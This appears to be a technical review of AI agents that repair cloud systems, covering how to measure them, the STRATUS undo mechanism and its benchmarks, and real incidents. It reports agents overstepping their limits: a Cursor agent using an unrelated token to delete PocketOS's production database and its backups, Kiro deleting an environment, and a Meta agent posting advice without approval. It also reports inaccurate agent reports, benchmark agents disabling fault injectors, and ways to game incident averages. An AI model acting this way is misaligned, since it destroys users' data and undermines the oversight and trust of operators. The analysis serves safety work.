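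An agent can also improve the average without helping anyone. If it opened 100 extra incidents for harmless alerts and closed each one after a minute, the original MTTR of 21 minutes would drop to 11. If engineers neglect the easy incidents for days, as in the study of AI cloud services, removing those incidents would lower the average instead of raising it.

The total minutes during which the service missed its objective are harder to distort, because they don't depend on how the company divides problems into incidents. Separate figures for each kind of incident also help. Zhao and colleagues also want developers to report how many eligible incidents an agent attempted and how often people had to step in. Otherwise, an agent can look good by taking only easy cases or passing unfinished work to engineers.

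### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would borrow most of its design from Narya. A company would randomly divide its services into two groups and give the agent to only one. Each service should stay in its group for months, like the machines in Narya's experiments, because engineers would still use techniques they learned from the agent after losing access to it. Both groups should have the same runbooks and early alerts, so that the agent is the only difference.

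Before the trial starts, the company should choose its main measure, preferably the number of minutes that a service misses its objective, counted from the start of the fault. It should also count harm, such as repairs that made things worse, alerts that the agent wrongly closed, and faults that returned within a week. Engineers must be free to ignore the agent or to ask for it in an emergency, but the company should still analyze each service in its original group. Otherwise, the hardest incidents could move from one group to the other.

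The number of incidents such a trial needs is moderate. A standard approximation for each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

where *r* is the typical length of an outage with the agent divided by the length without it, and σ measures how much the logarithms of those lengths vary. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose σ is 1.2, which means that about two-thirds of outages last between a third of the typical time and three times as long. Detecting a halving (*r* = 0.5) would then take about 47 incidents per group, and detecting a 20% cut (*r* = 0.8) about 450. Assigning whole services would raise both numbers, since incidents in one service resemble each other. Meta has recorded enough incidents for either. A company with 50 incidents a year could detect only a very large effect.

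Companies have run experiments on this scale before. *Deoxys* (2024) describes how Microsoft tested a new system for handling unhealthy machines against its old policy for more than two months, in 23 regions and on about a third of its machines. Microsoft limited the comparison to cases without a clear diagnostic signal, where the choice of policy could matter most. That system chose actions for machines. A trial of an agent that advises people would be messier, because engineers would differ in whether they trusted it.

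Even a large trial would contain few of the worst outages, in which several things fail at once, but researchers could study those on test systems. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent looks after a running application while faults, including bad code and configuration changes, arrive faster and faster and begin to overlap. The application keeps running after each repair, so researchers can see whether one repair makes the next incident harder to resolve.

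## STRATUS: letting an agent repair a system if it can undo the repair

An agent that tries to repair a running system can leave it harder to repair. If it changes a setting unrelated to the fault, the next attempt has to fix both the fault and the bad setting. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that lets an agent attempt a repair only if software can undo it.

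Researchers at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM want STRATUS to handle incidents without a person. Unlike AWS's agent, which waits for an engineer to approve every change, STRATUS acts without approval, so its undo mechanism has to limit the damage from a bad decision.

### From detection to repair

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection agent checks the system's logs, traces and state for failures. The diagnosis agent uses traces to map which service calls which, picks a likely starting point and searches for the cause. Neither can change the system. The mitigation agent plans a repair, breaks it into commands and runs them, and the undo agent reverses the commands if the repair fails.

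An ordinary program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next. In the researchers' experience, having agents converse or debate works poorly for incident response, which needs quick decisions and clear reasoning about safety.

The mitigation agent acts mainly through kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, and software screens each command before it runs. For example, the software rejects any command to delete a namespace, a named group of resources that can contain a whole application. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session, because the agent would wait until it ran out of time. With GPT-4o, about one command in ten would have hung without this screening.

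After each attempt, STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the components are healthy. If all the checks pass, it stops. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the attempt, and the mitigation agent receives a summary of what went wrong and tries again, up to nine times. Any one of these checks can mislead. In one test where a container was running the wrong program, Kubernetes showed every container as healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed.

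### Transactional Non-Regression

Database designers have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to repairs with a rule they call Transactional Non-Regression. Under this rule, STRATUS undoes any repair attempt that leaves the system worse than before.

To decide what counts as worse, the rule gives every state *s* of the system a severity:

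$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

|*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about performance) and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive numbers that set how much each kind of trouble counts. If the whole system is down, a state written ⊥, the severity is infinite.

Before the first command, STRATUS records the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$. The mitigation agent then runs its commands, which bring the system to $s_{\text{post}}$. STRATUS keeps the changes, or "commits" them, only if

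$$s_{\text{post}} \neq \bot \quad \text{and} \quad \mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}})$$

and otherwise restores $s_{\text{pre}}$. It follows that severity between attempts never exceeds its value when the incident began. Reading telemetry doesn't change the system, a committed attempt cannot have raised the severity, and an undone attempt returns it to where it was. Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof by induction over the sequence of states.

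In one example, an agent shuts down a service, updates it to a faulty version and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the attempt and severity returns to 15. In another, the agent moves programs off a machine. Severity first rises from 12 to 18 but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the change.

The rule limits how severe the problem can be at the end of a repair, but not during it. The proof covers only the states that the other agents can see, which exclude everything in the middle of an attempt, but customers are still affected by what happens then. In the first example, they experience a severity of 30, and an agent that retries nine times could put them through something similar ten times.

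Whether STRATUS undoes a repair also depends on what its severity measure counts. If all the weights are equal, an attempt that clears two alerts but breaks one promise to customers passes. So does an attempt that corrupts orders without triggering an alert. A live system also changes on its own. In the payment incident, retries could increase during a correct rollback, and STRATUS would undo the rollback because severity had gone up.

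### One writer, faithful undo and a limit on commands

The proof makes three assumptions, and STRATUS has a mechanism for each. The first is that only one agent changes the system at a time. A lock stops the mitigation and undo agents from running together, and the other two agents don't have permission to change anything.

The second assumption, faithful undo, is that reversing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly:

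$$U(s_{\text{post}}) = s_{\text{pre}}$$

STRATUS implements the undo operation, *U*, as a stack, a list whose newest entry is always removed first. Each time the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS adds the command and the previous state of the affected object. The undo agent works back through the entries until none are left. Kubernetes suits this method because engineers specify the state they want and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match it, so restoring the old description usually restores the old state. STRATUS blocks actions that it can't reverse or converts them into ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

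The third assumption is that each attempt contains at most *K* commands, which limits the risk of that attempt. Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20 after testing different step limits. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems with a limit of three steps and about 54% with a limit of ten. Raising the limit beyond 15 helped little.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if these assumptions do. Chen and colleagues themselves concede that perfect undo is still difficult for data inside applications and effects outside the system.

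### A wrong storage class and its undo

The paper includes a full record of one failed repair. The test application is a hotel-booking site whose services keep their data in separate databases. Each database's request for disk space specifies a storage class, which describes how Kubernetes should provide the disk. The testers redeployed the site without its storage classes. Six databases could not start, and the services that needed them kept crashing.

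The agent first followed a false lead. The front page had logged a failure to connect to Consul, the directory the services use to find one another. Consul was running normally, and the agent declared the problem solved without changing anything. A test then sent 117 requests, and all failed.

The agent next read the log of geo, the location service. It correctly found that geo could not reach its database because the database was waiting for a disk from a storage class, "geo-storage", that did not exist. The agent then created "geo-storage" but told Kubernetes to get the disks from Amazon's storage service, which could not supply them to this test system. The database kept waiting, and the attempt failed.

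The undo agent took the only entry off the stack and deleted the new storage class. The deletion mattered because Kubernetes does not let anyone change the disk supplier of an existing storage class. If the wrong class had stayed, overwriting it with the right one would have produced an error.

The formal rule, Transactional Non-Regression, would not have required this undo. The useless storage class had not made anything worse, so the attempt met the condition for committing. Chen and colleagues' software is stricter than their rule because it also undoes attempts that merely fail to restore service, and that helped in this case.

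In the second attempt, the agent listed the storage classes that worked, saw that they used local disks, and created all six missing classes the same way. After five minutes the databases were running and all 117 test requests succeeded. The agent had also restarted Consul, which was healthy, and in its closing report it still blamed Consul for part of the failure. The problem took about 14 minutes and cost $6.70 in model fees, more than any other problem in its set.

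### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Both run a live application, break it and let the agent change it, unlike the diagnosis tests that use frozen telemetry. AIOpsLab has 13 problems that require a repair, and ITBench has 18. Each benchmark comes with a reference agent, and Chen and colleagues also ran two others on AIOpsLab: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash, which Microsoft researchers developed for recurring incidents.

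The table gives the share of problems each agent repaired, all with the model GPT-4o.

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's reference agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Flash | 38.5% | not tested |
| ReAct | 23.1% | not tested |

With weaker models, STRATUS still outperformed the reference agent but repaired far fewer problems. On AIOpsLab it scored 23.1% with both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, while the reference agent scored 7.7% and 15.4% respectively. With GPT-4o, STRATUS took an average of over 13 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for the reference agent, and cost about four times as much.

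STRATUS repaired nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying, but only three when it retried without undoing. With a single attempt, it repaired two. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the score also varied with temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from zero to 0.4, the score fell from 69.2% to 46.2%, then rose to 56.4% at 0.6. These swings suggest that a ten-point gap means little on this test. The 46-point gap between retrying with and without undo is harder to attribute to chance.

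On ITBench, removing undo did not change STRATUS's results. In eight of the 18 problems, the injected fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs, because the tool that caused the fault did not recognise the restarted copies. STRATUS discovered this and restarted the programs one by one, which accounts for eight of its nine successes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work for real faults that persist, such as bad configurations. Many of the agent's mistakes also did not interfere with its next attempt. For instance, if it gives a program a nonexistent version, it can correct the name.

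The ITBench score is therefore a poor measure of repair skill. Together, the two benchmarks give better evidence about undo, which helps when a failed attempt leaves behind something that blocks the next one, as the wrong storage class did.

### Undo with newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests STRATUS with newer ones. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked on STRATUS. Its live benchmark has 90 problems, including disk errors, faults in the operating system and several failures at once. The benchmark hides its fault-injection tools, because agents could find and switch off such tools in AIOpsLab and ITBench.

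Each agent tried every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise". The noise consisted of two brief disturbances every five minutes, which were unrelated to the fault and went away on their own.

| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, noisy | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet | Diagnosed and repaired, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
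| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS's top repair score in the quiet system. But STRATUS's lead over Claude Code with the same model was only about eight runs out of 270, and they don't report any runs without undo. In the noisy system, which is closer to production, Claude Code was ahead by 15 points. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, noise cut STRATUS's repair rate from 59.0% to 30.8%, while Claude Code's stayed at around 75%.

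Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to seize on the first plausible anomaly, which might be noise. Noise may also mislead STRATUS when it checks a repair. If an unrelated disturbance starts just as it checks, STRATUS could undo a good repair, and if one ends then, a useless repair could appear to have worked. Clark and colleagues did not test this explanation.

With Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, STRATUS repaired 62% of the problems it had initially misdiagnosed. These took an average of 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 when the diagnosis was right. Undo makes this trial and error possible. On a test system, it only takes time and adds model fees, but in production, customers would be using the service during every attempt.

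Undo can still be useful for a strong model. The rule's main purpose is to limit the harm from failed repairs, and a success rate doesn't measure that harm. A success rate counts only whether the system ended up healthy, so a failure that left the system unchanged counts the same as one that left it much worse. A better test would record the state of the system after every failure. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, reports a related figure for DualLane, an agent in production use, which had a 7.1% rate of errors that the agent itself caused.

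### A database migration, as an illustration

The following example is invented, and Chen and colleagues did not test STRATUS on it. An online shop stores its orders in a table and gives each order a number. The column for these numbers has 32 bits, so it cannot hold a value above 2,147,483,647. The shop has 100 million numbers left and adds 500 orders a second:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{500} = 200{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.3 \text{ days}$$

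After that, the database will reject every new order. An agent notices and proposes moving the numbers to a 64-bit column, which would not realistically fill up.

A single command can change the column in place, but depending on the database, it may rewrite the whole table and lock it until the rewrite finishes. If the table has about 2.05 billion rows and the database rewrites 200,000 a second, the shop can't take orders for almost three hours. Undoing the change would take another rewrite.

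Engineers therefore usually prefer a staged migration, in which the old and new columns exist side by side for a while.

| Stage | How to undo it | Is the undo faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an empty 64-bit column | Drop it | Yes |
| Write each new number to both columns | Stop writing to the new one | Yes |
| Copy the old numbers in small batches | Discard the copies | Yes |
| Switch reads to the new column | Switch back | Yes, while every number still fits the old column |
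| The first number above 2,147,483,647 arrives | The old column cannot store it | No |
| Drop the old column | Rebuild it, if every number still fits | No |

To finish before the numbers run out, the database must copy more than 10,000 rows a second, day and night, without slowing the shop down. If the agent starts a day later, the required rate rises to about 18,000 rows a second.

In the fifth row of the table, a customer, not the agent, acts by placing an order. Shortly before that, the shop has to stop writing to the old column, or every order will fail. Once the customer has ordered, the old version of the shop can no longer read all the orders. To go back, engineers would have to delete or renumber the new orders, and customers may already have the order numbers in their confirmation emails.

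Dropping the old column also makes a faithful undo impossible, even if every number still fits. Adding a column with the same name would only create an empty one. Someone would have to copy two billion numbers into it, which is a second migration rather than an undo. A backup would contain the old column but none of the orders placed since the backup was made.

The severity measure misses both points. The shop works as well a minute after the drop as a minute before, so the attempt meets the condition for committing even though it can no longer be undone. The change in place would also pass, because it raises the severity for three hours but the rule compares only the severity at the beginning and the end.

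The assumption of a single writer is false, because STRATUS's lock stops its own agents from interfering with one another but doesn't stop customers from changing the data. If the agent saved a copy of the database and restored it ten minutes later, it would erase the 300,000 orders placed in between, yet the proof requires exactly that restoration. A sensible undo would reverse only the agent's changes, which is a different operation from *U*.

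The limit of 20 commands gives little protection either, because it counts commands rather than time or data. The change in place is a single command. Copying would need batches of about 100 million rows to fit into 20 commands, so the agent would have to spread the migration over many transactions. Under the formal rule, the agent can no longer return to the previous starting point after each commit, so the guarantee applies only to individual steps, not to the whole migration.

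STRATUS might refuse to drop the column, since it is supposed to reject destructive actions. But its published screening rules concern Kubernetes commands and may not recognise a destructive database command. An agent could still do much of this work safely, because the first four stages are easy to reverse. It would make sense for a person to decide how to proceed as the limit approaches. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure. For the shop, that would mean practising the switch back on a copy of the database while the old column still holds every number.

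### Actions that no rollback reverses

Some actions are irreversible as soon as they happen. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for safer agents, notes that saved state may not help with sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services. If an agent wrongly tells 50,000 customers that their data is lost, it can send a correction, but it can't make them forget the first message. Engineers call such a correction a compensating action, which counteracts an effect without restoring the earlier state.

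Losing backups is worse in one respect, because other repairs depend on them. STRATUS moves a file instead of deleting it, but this protects the file only if the agent can't empty the place it moved the file to. An AI agent caused this kind of loss at the company PocketOS when it deleted data.

Restarts are harder to classify. STRATUS allows them, and Kubernetes soon replaces a program that the agent has stopped, but the contents of the program's memory and the requests it was handling are lost. In the payment incident, the memory could have shown that the cache had no size limit. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores how easily a system called GuardedAct can reverse each type of repair, on a scale from 0 to 1. A configuration rollback gets 0.90 and a restart gets 0.10.

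GuardedAct combines this score, *r*, with the blast radius *B*, a measure of how much of the system the action *a* could affect:

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r(a))$$

$B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. The agent may act alone if *RC*, the rollback confidence, is at least 0.6, and otherwise has to ask a person. Because *RC* depends on the other candidates, an action's score can rise without the action becoming safer. If a restart is the only candidate, its *RC* is 0.10 and the agent must ask. If there is a second candidate with ten times the blast radius, the same restart scores 0.91 and needs no approval.

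*Can You Undo It?* (2026) instead sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, and an action's class depends on the particular installation. A file edit is reversible only if a saved copy exists and nobody has changed the file since. If a colleague has changed it, restoring the copy may erase their work, a smaller version of the shop's problem with its 300,000 orders.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that can reverse an effect in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, were the rarest.

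Undo can't reverse these effects, so some researchers delay them. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) has an agent prepare its irreversible actions, then holds them until software has checked the whole sequence. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also makes a transaction wait until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive, which handles several agents writing at once. *POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS for letting people inspect the rollback path only after the agent has acted, because STRATUS builds the undo stack as the agent works.

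Delay works for a message to customers, which can wait until the repair is confirmed. It is less useful when the irreversible action is the repair itself. If the shop's disk is full and the agent plans to delete old backups to make room, delaying the deletion also delays the recovery.

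## Production damage traced to AI agents and their advice

PocketOS, the company where an AI agent deleted a database and its backups, sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion, and most press reports draw on it. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published its own a few days later. Crane and Railway agree on how the deletion happened, but disagree on what happened to the backups and how far customers could limit an access token.

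### One request to Railway

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

1. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, an agent was working on a routine task in staging, PocketOS's copy of the system for testing. The agent belonged to Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that one part of a system has a different password or key from the one another part expects.
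3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway.
4. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
5. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database.

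Crane does not explain the choice to repair a login by deleting a disk. A plausible reason is that some database packages set their password only when they first start on an empty disk, so developers often wipe a test database and let it start again. That does little harm in staging. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed that the volume belonged to production.

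Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, so his team restored the most recent copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

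### What Railway confirms, and what only Crane reports

Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He uses the article to promote Railway's safer products, but he also concedes several faults.

| Detail | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| An agent found a token and used it to delete a production volume | Reports it | Confirms it |
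| Railway carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation | Reports it | Confirms it, and has since added a 48-hour delay |
| The token gave access to everything in the account | Reports it, and claims every Railway token does | Confirms it, but lists narrower tokens |
| The backups went with the volume | Reports it | Replies that they looked unavailable on the dashboard, and that it kept other copies |
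| The deletion took nine seconds | Reports it | Does not mention it |

Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the agent used an older route that had no such delay.

Each side is partly right about the tokens. Abdelwahab describes tokens that work only within one project or environment, and a staging-only token should have failed on a production volume. He admits that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. But these narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, not which operations it can perform, so Crane seems right that he could not have created an ordinary token limited to domain operations.

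Critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. This makes no practical difference, because an agent that can read a file containing a token and send web requests has whatever access the token gives.

Cursor and Anthropic have not confirmed any of Crane's claims, so the model's name, the task and the agent's instructions are known only from his account. Leib (2026) asked both companies for comment for the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* noted that neither had made a public statement. Crane quotes Cursor's advertising for "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering production, but he does not mention whether he had switched them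 on or whether the agent needed his approval before running a command.

### How much data came back

The reports conflict on this point mainly because they date from different days. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial backup with significant gaps, which was correct when Crane published his post. On the evening of Sunday 26 April, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered the recent data from the company's separate disaster backup. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's message announcing the recovery and adds that PocketOS seemed to be running smoothly again. Euronews also reports Crane's confirmation, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data".

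The Deep Dive also reports the recovery but claims that a three-month gap remains, which is probably a mistake. The backup that PocketOS used over the weekend was three months old, and the article seems to have assumed that Railway's newer copy had the same gap. Crane had already contacted lawyers and was urging Railway's other customers to reconsider, so he would probably have complained if months of bookings were still missing, but he thanked Cooper instead. Nobody outside the two companies has published a check of the restored database, so a small loss is possible, but a three-month gap is very unlikely.

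The widely repeated figure of 30 hours is too short because it covers only the time up to when Crane wrote his post. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, from Friday afternoon until Sunday evening, though it ran on the old backup for part of that time.

Both men told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact, so most of the two days passed before anyone at Railway used the copy. Crane's explanations of the delay are inconsistent. In his post, he describes a reply from Cooper soon after the deletion, then complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. He later told Leib that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out.

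PocketOS was also lucky in how the agent deleted its data. Another Railway customer, who accidentally wiped the contents of a database with a database command, asked for the same help in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway's staff replied that the cases were very different because the agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway can recover from a snapshot, while this customer had deleted data inside a volume that still existed. If the agent had logged in to PocketOS's database and removed the tables one by one, the bookings might have been permanently lost.

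### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The reply quoted an instruction never to guess, then stated that the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls the reply a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony "on the record". Live Science took the headline of its article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the reply.

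The model generated its reply from a conversation that included the project's rules, the record of the deletion and a question from Crane that assumed something had gone badly wrong. An apology listing the broken rules is a likely response to such a conversation, whatever caused the deletion. The claim that the agent mistook the volume for a staging one may be true, and it fits the routine task, but an invented explanation would read much the same.

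The reply is also inaccurate about the rules. The rule it quotes at greatest length forbids destructive git commands, which change a project's record of its code. Deleting a volume through Railway's interface is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have objected to the deletion too, but the agent did not violate the rule as written.

The full log of the session, including anything the model wrote before it sent the request, would be better evidence, but Crane has not published it. Someone could also recreate the situation on a test system and run it many times, changing one thing at a time. If labeling the volume "production" stopped the agent from deleting it, that would support the mistaken-identity explanation.

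### An operations agent with the same token

Cursor's agent writes software, and nobody had asked it to handle an incident. An operations agent could have caused the same loss, because Railway's interface checked whether the token was valid but not what kind of program sent it or why. Abdelwahab compares the agent's request with one from an ordinary deployment script, which would have received the same response.

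Operations agents may be more likely to get into this position. Expired and mismatched credentials are a common cause of outages, so an agent that investigates outages will often encounter them. It looks for the cause in code repositories and configuration files, where developers leave tokens. It also works while the service is down, when a quick reset is most tempting.

AWS and Microsoft block their agents from deleting resources in their own clouds, but those blocks do not apply if an agent finds a token for another company's cloud. If the customer has also given the agent a general tool for running scripts or sending web requests, it could use that token much as Cursor's agent did. A read-only role prevents an agent from making changes only if the agent cannot access a credential with broader permissions.

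### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

Amazon also had a destructive change, four months before PocketOS, and disputes what caused it. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the article described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December to a system that AWS customers use. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

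Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson also told Seeking Alpha that Kiro requests authorisation before any action unless a user configures it otherwise, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

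Amazon and the newspaper agree that Cost Explorer failed in December, and an Amazon spokesperson also confirmed this to Reuters. The newspaper attributes the 13-hour figure and the decision to delete the environment to anonymous sources, and Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies either detail. The alleged second outage is best left out of the count because Amazon denies it and no public evidence supports it.

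Gizmodo replied to Amazon's argument that an AI agent had made the error, even though a person could have made it too. Amazon still has a good case on prevention, because narrower permissions would have stopped both a careless engineer and Kiro. The role is a strong candidate for the root cause as Zhao and colleagues use the term, because an operator could have corrected it beforehand.

But the role explains only why someone could delete the environment, not why they would choose to. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have made a smaller repair to a service that customers were using, but Amazon hasn't published enough to tell. It also hasn't said whether an engineer approved the change or had turned off Kiro's approval requests. If someone did approve it, the approval step failed too.

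### Advice from an outdated page

In March 2026, Amazon's online shop had several outages within a week. In one, which Amazon attributed to a faulty software deployment, customers could not complete purchases or see prices for nearly six hours, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, written for Fortune, Roytburg (2026) reports both the Financial Times's claims and Amazon's. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for an internal Amazon meeting. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. CNBC separately obtained internal documents and reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, acknowledged that the company had not fully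 established safeguards for generative AI.

Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that the meeting was routine and that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. According to the company, only one involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance. It also denies the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI, and points out that the newspaper corrected some of its first claims.

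Amazon admits the wiki page incident, so that part of the account is reliable. The company has not identified which outage the bad advice contributed to, so the six-hour failure cannot be attributed to an AI tool on this evidence, although Fortune's headline links the website's crashes to that advice.

Amazon also overstates its case, in the other direction, when it describes the cause as "unrelated to AI". It argues that its systems let one team's error do more damage than it should have. That explains how the error spread, but the tool's advice helps to explain why the engineer made it.

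An agent that turns an old wiki page into a recommendation may leave out signs that the page is outdated, such as its date or a mention of a system the company has since replaced. A person reading the page directly could notice those signs, though the engineer might still have made a mistake. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the tool went beyond what was on the page, but the company has published neither the page nor the advice.

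### A forum answer at Meta

Meta's incident began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and that the agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

A second employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees had unauthorised access to systems containing sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

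The word "rogue" in both headlines is misleading. The agent is only known to have published a forum post without approval. A person made the change that exposed the data, using permissions Meta had given them. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that the agent "acted without approval, leading to unauthorized exposure", from which a reader could easily conclude that the agent itself had exposed the data.

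Posting the answer without approval still mattered, because the engineer might have spotted the mistake if they had seen the answer first. Once it was on the forum, readers may have assumed that a colleague had checked it. Microsoft's agent can also post messages without approval in Review mode, and customers who think messages are harmless may not realize how much this lets the agent do.

Meta has not published the advice, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the error was. The reports also don't explain what ended the exposure. No rollback could have undone the exposure of data that people had already read.

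### How a read-only agent causes harm

The four incidents differ in who made the damaging change.

| Incident | Who made the change | Permission that made the harm possible | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A coding agent | A token for the whole Railway account, stored in a file | Railway's separate disaster copy; payment records and emails until then |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The Kiro agent, according to the Financial Times | A role with the wrong permissions | The fault stayed within one service in one region |
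| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | An engineer who followed an AI tool's advice | Amazon has not named it; the systems let the error spread | Unknown |
| Meta, March 2026 | An employee who followed an agent's advice | The employee's own access | It ended within two hours, and only employees could see the data |

A narrower token or role would have stopped the changes at PocketOS and in Cost Explorer. It would not have helped in the other two incidents unless the company had also narrowed the permissions employees need for their work. Amazon's tool made no changes, as far as the company has described it. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, it would be a copilot or a read-only investigator, one of the levels that look safest.

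An agent that only gives advice relies on people to catch its mistakes. The expected number of bad changes is roughly

$$H = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

where *N* is the number of recommendations that engineers receive, *e* is the share that would do damage if someone followed them, and *c* is the share of those that engineers catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them are dangerous and engineers catch 80% of the dangerous ones. Ten bad changes get through. A better model then cuts the dangerous share to 3%, but the engineers have come to trust the agent and catch only half. Now 15 get through.

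These numbers are invented, but engineers at a company the size of PocketOS or Amazon have good reason to check an agent's work less as it gets better, because checking takes time and usually finds nothing. They have even less time during an outage. A new colleague of Palcuie's might have followed Claude's advice to add servers after a cache loss, which would have wasted the company's money and prolonged the incident even if Claude had no write access.

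### Why these reports give no accident rate

Counting such cases can't show whether agents are dangerous. That would require an accident rate, which is the number of accidents divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and neither number is known.

News reports miss an unknown share of the accidents. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, according to Leib, but the Amazon and Meta incidents became public only because someone passed internal information to journalists. An apology from the agent makes a story more attractive. This happened again in September 2026, when *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

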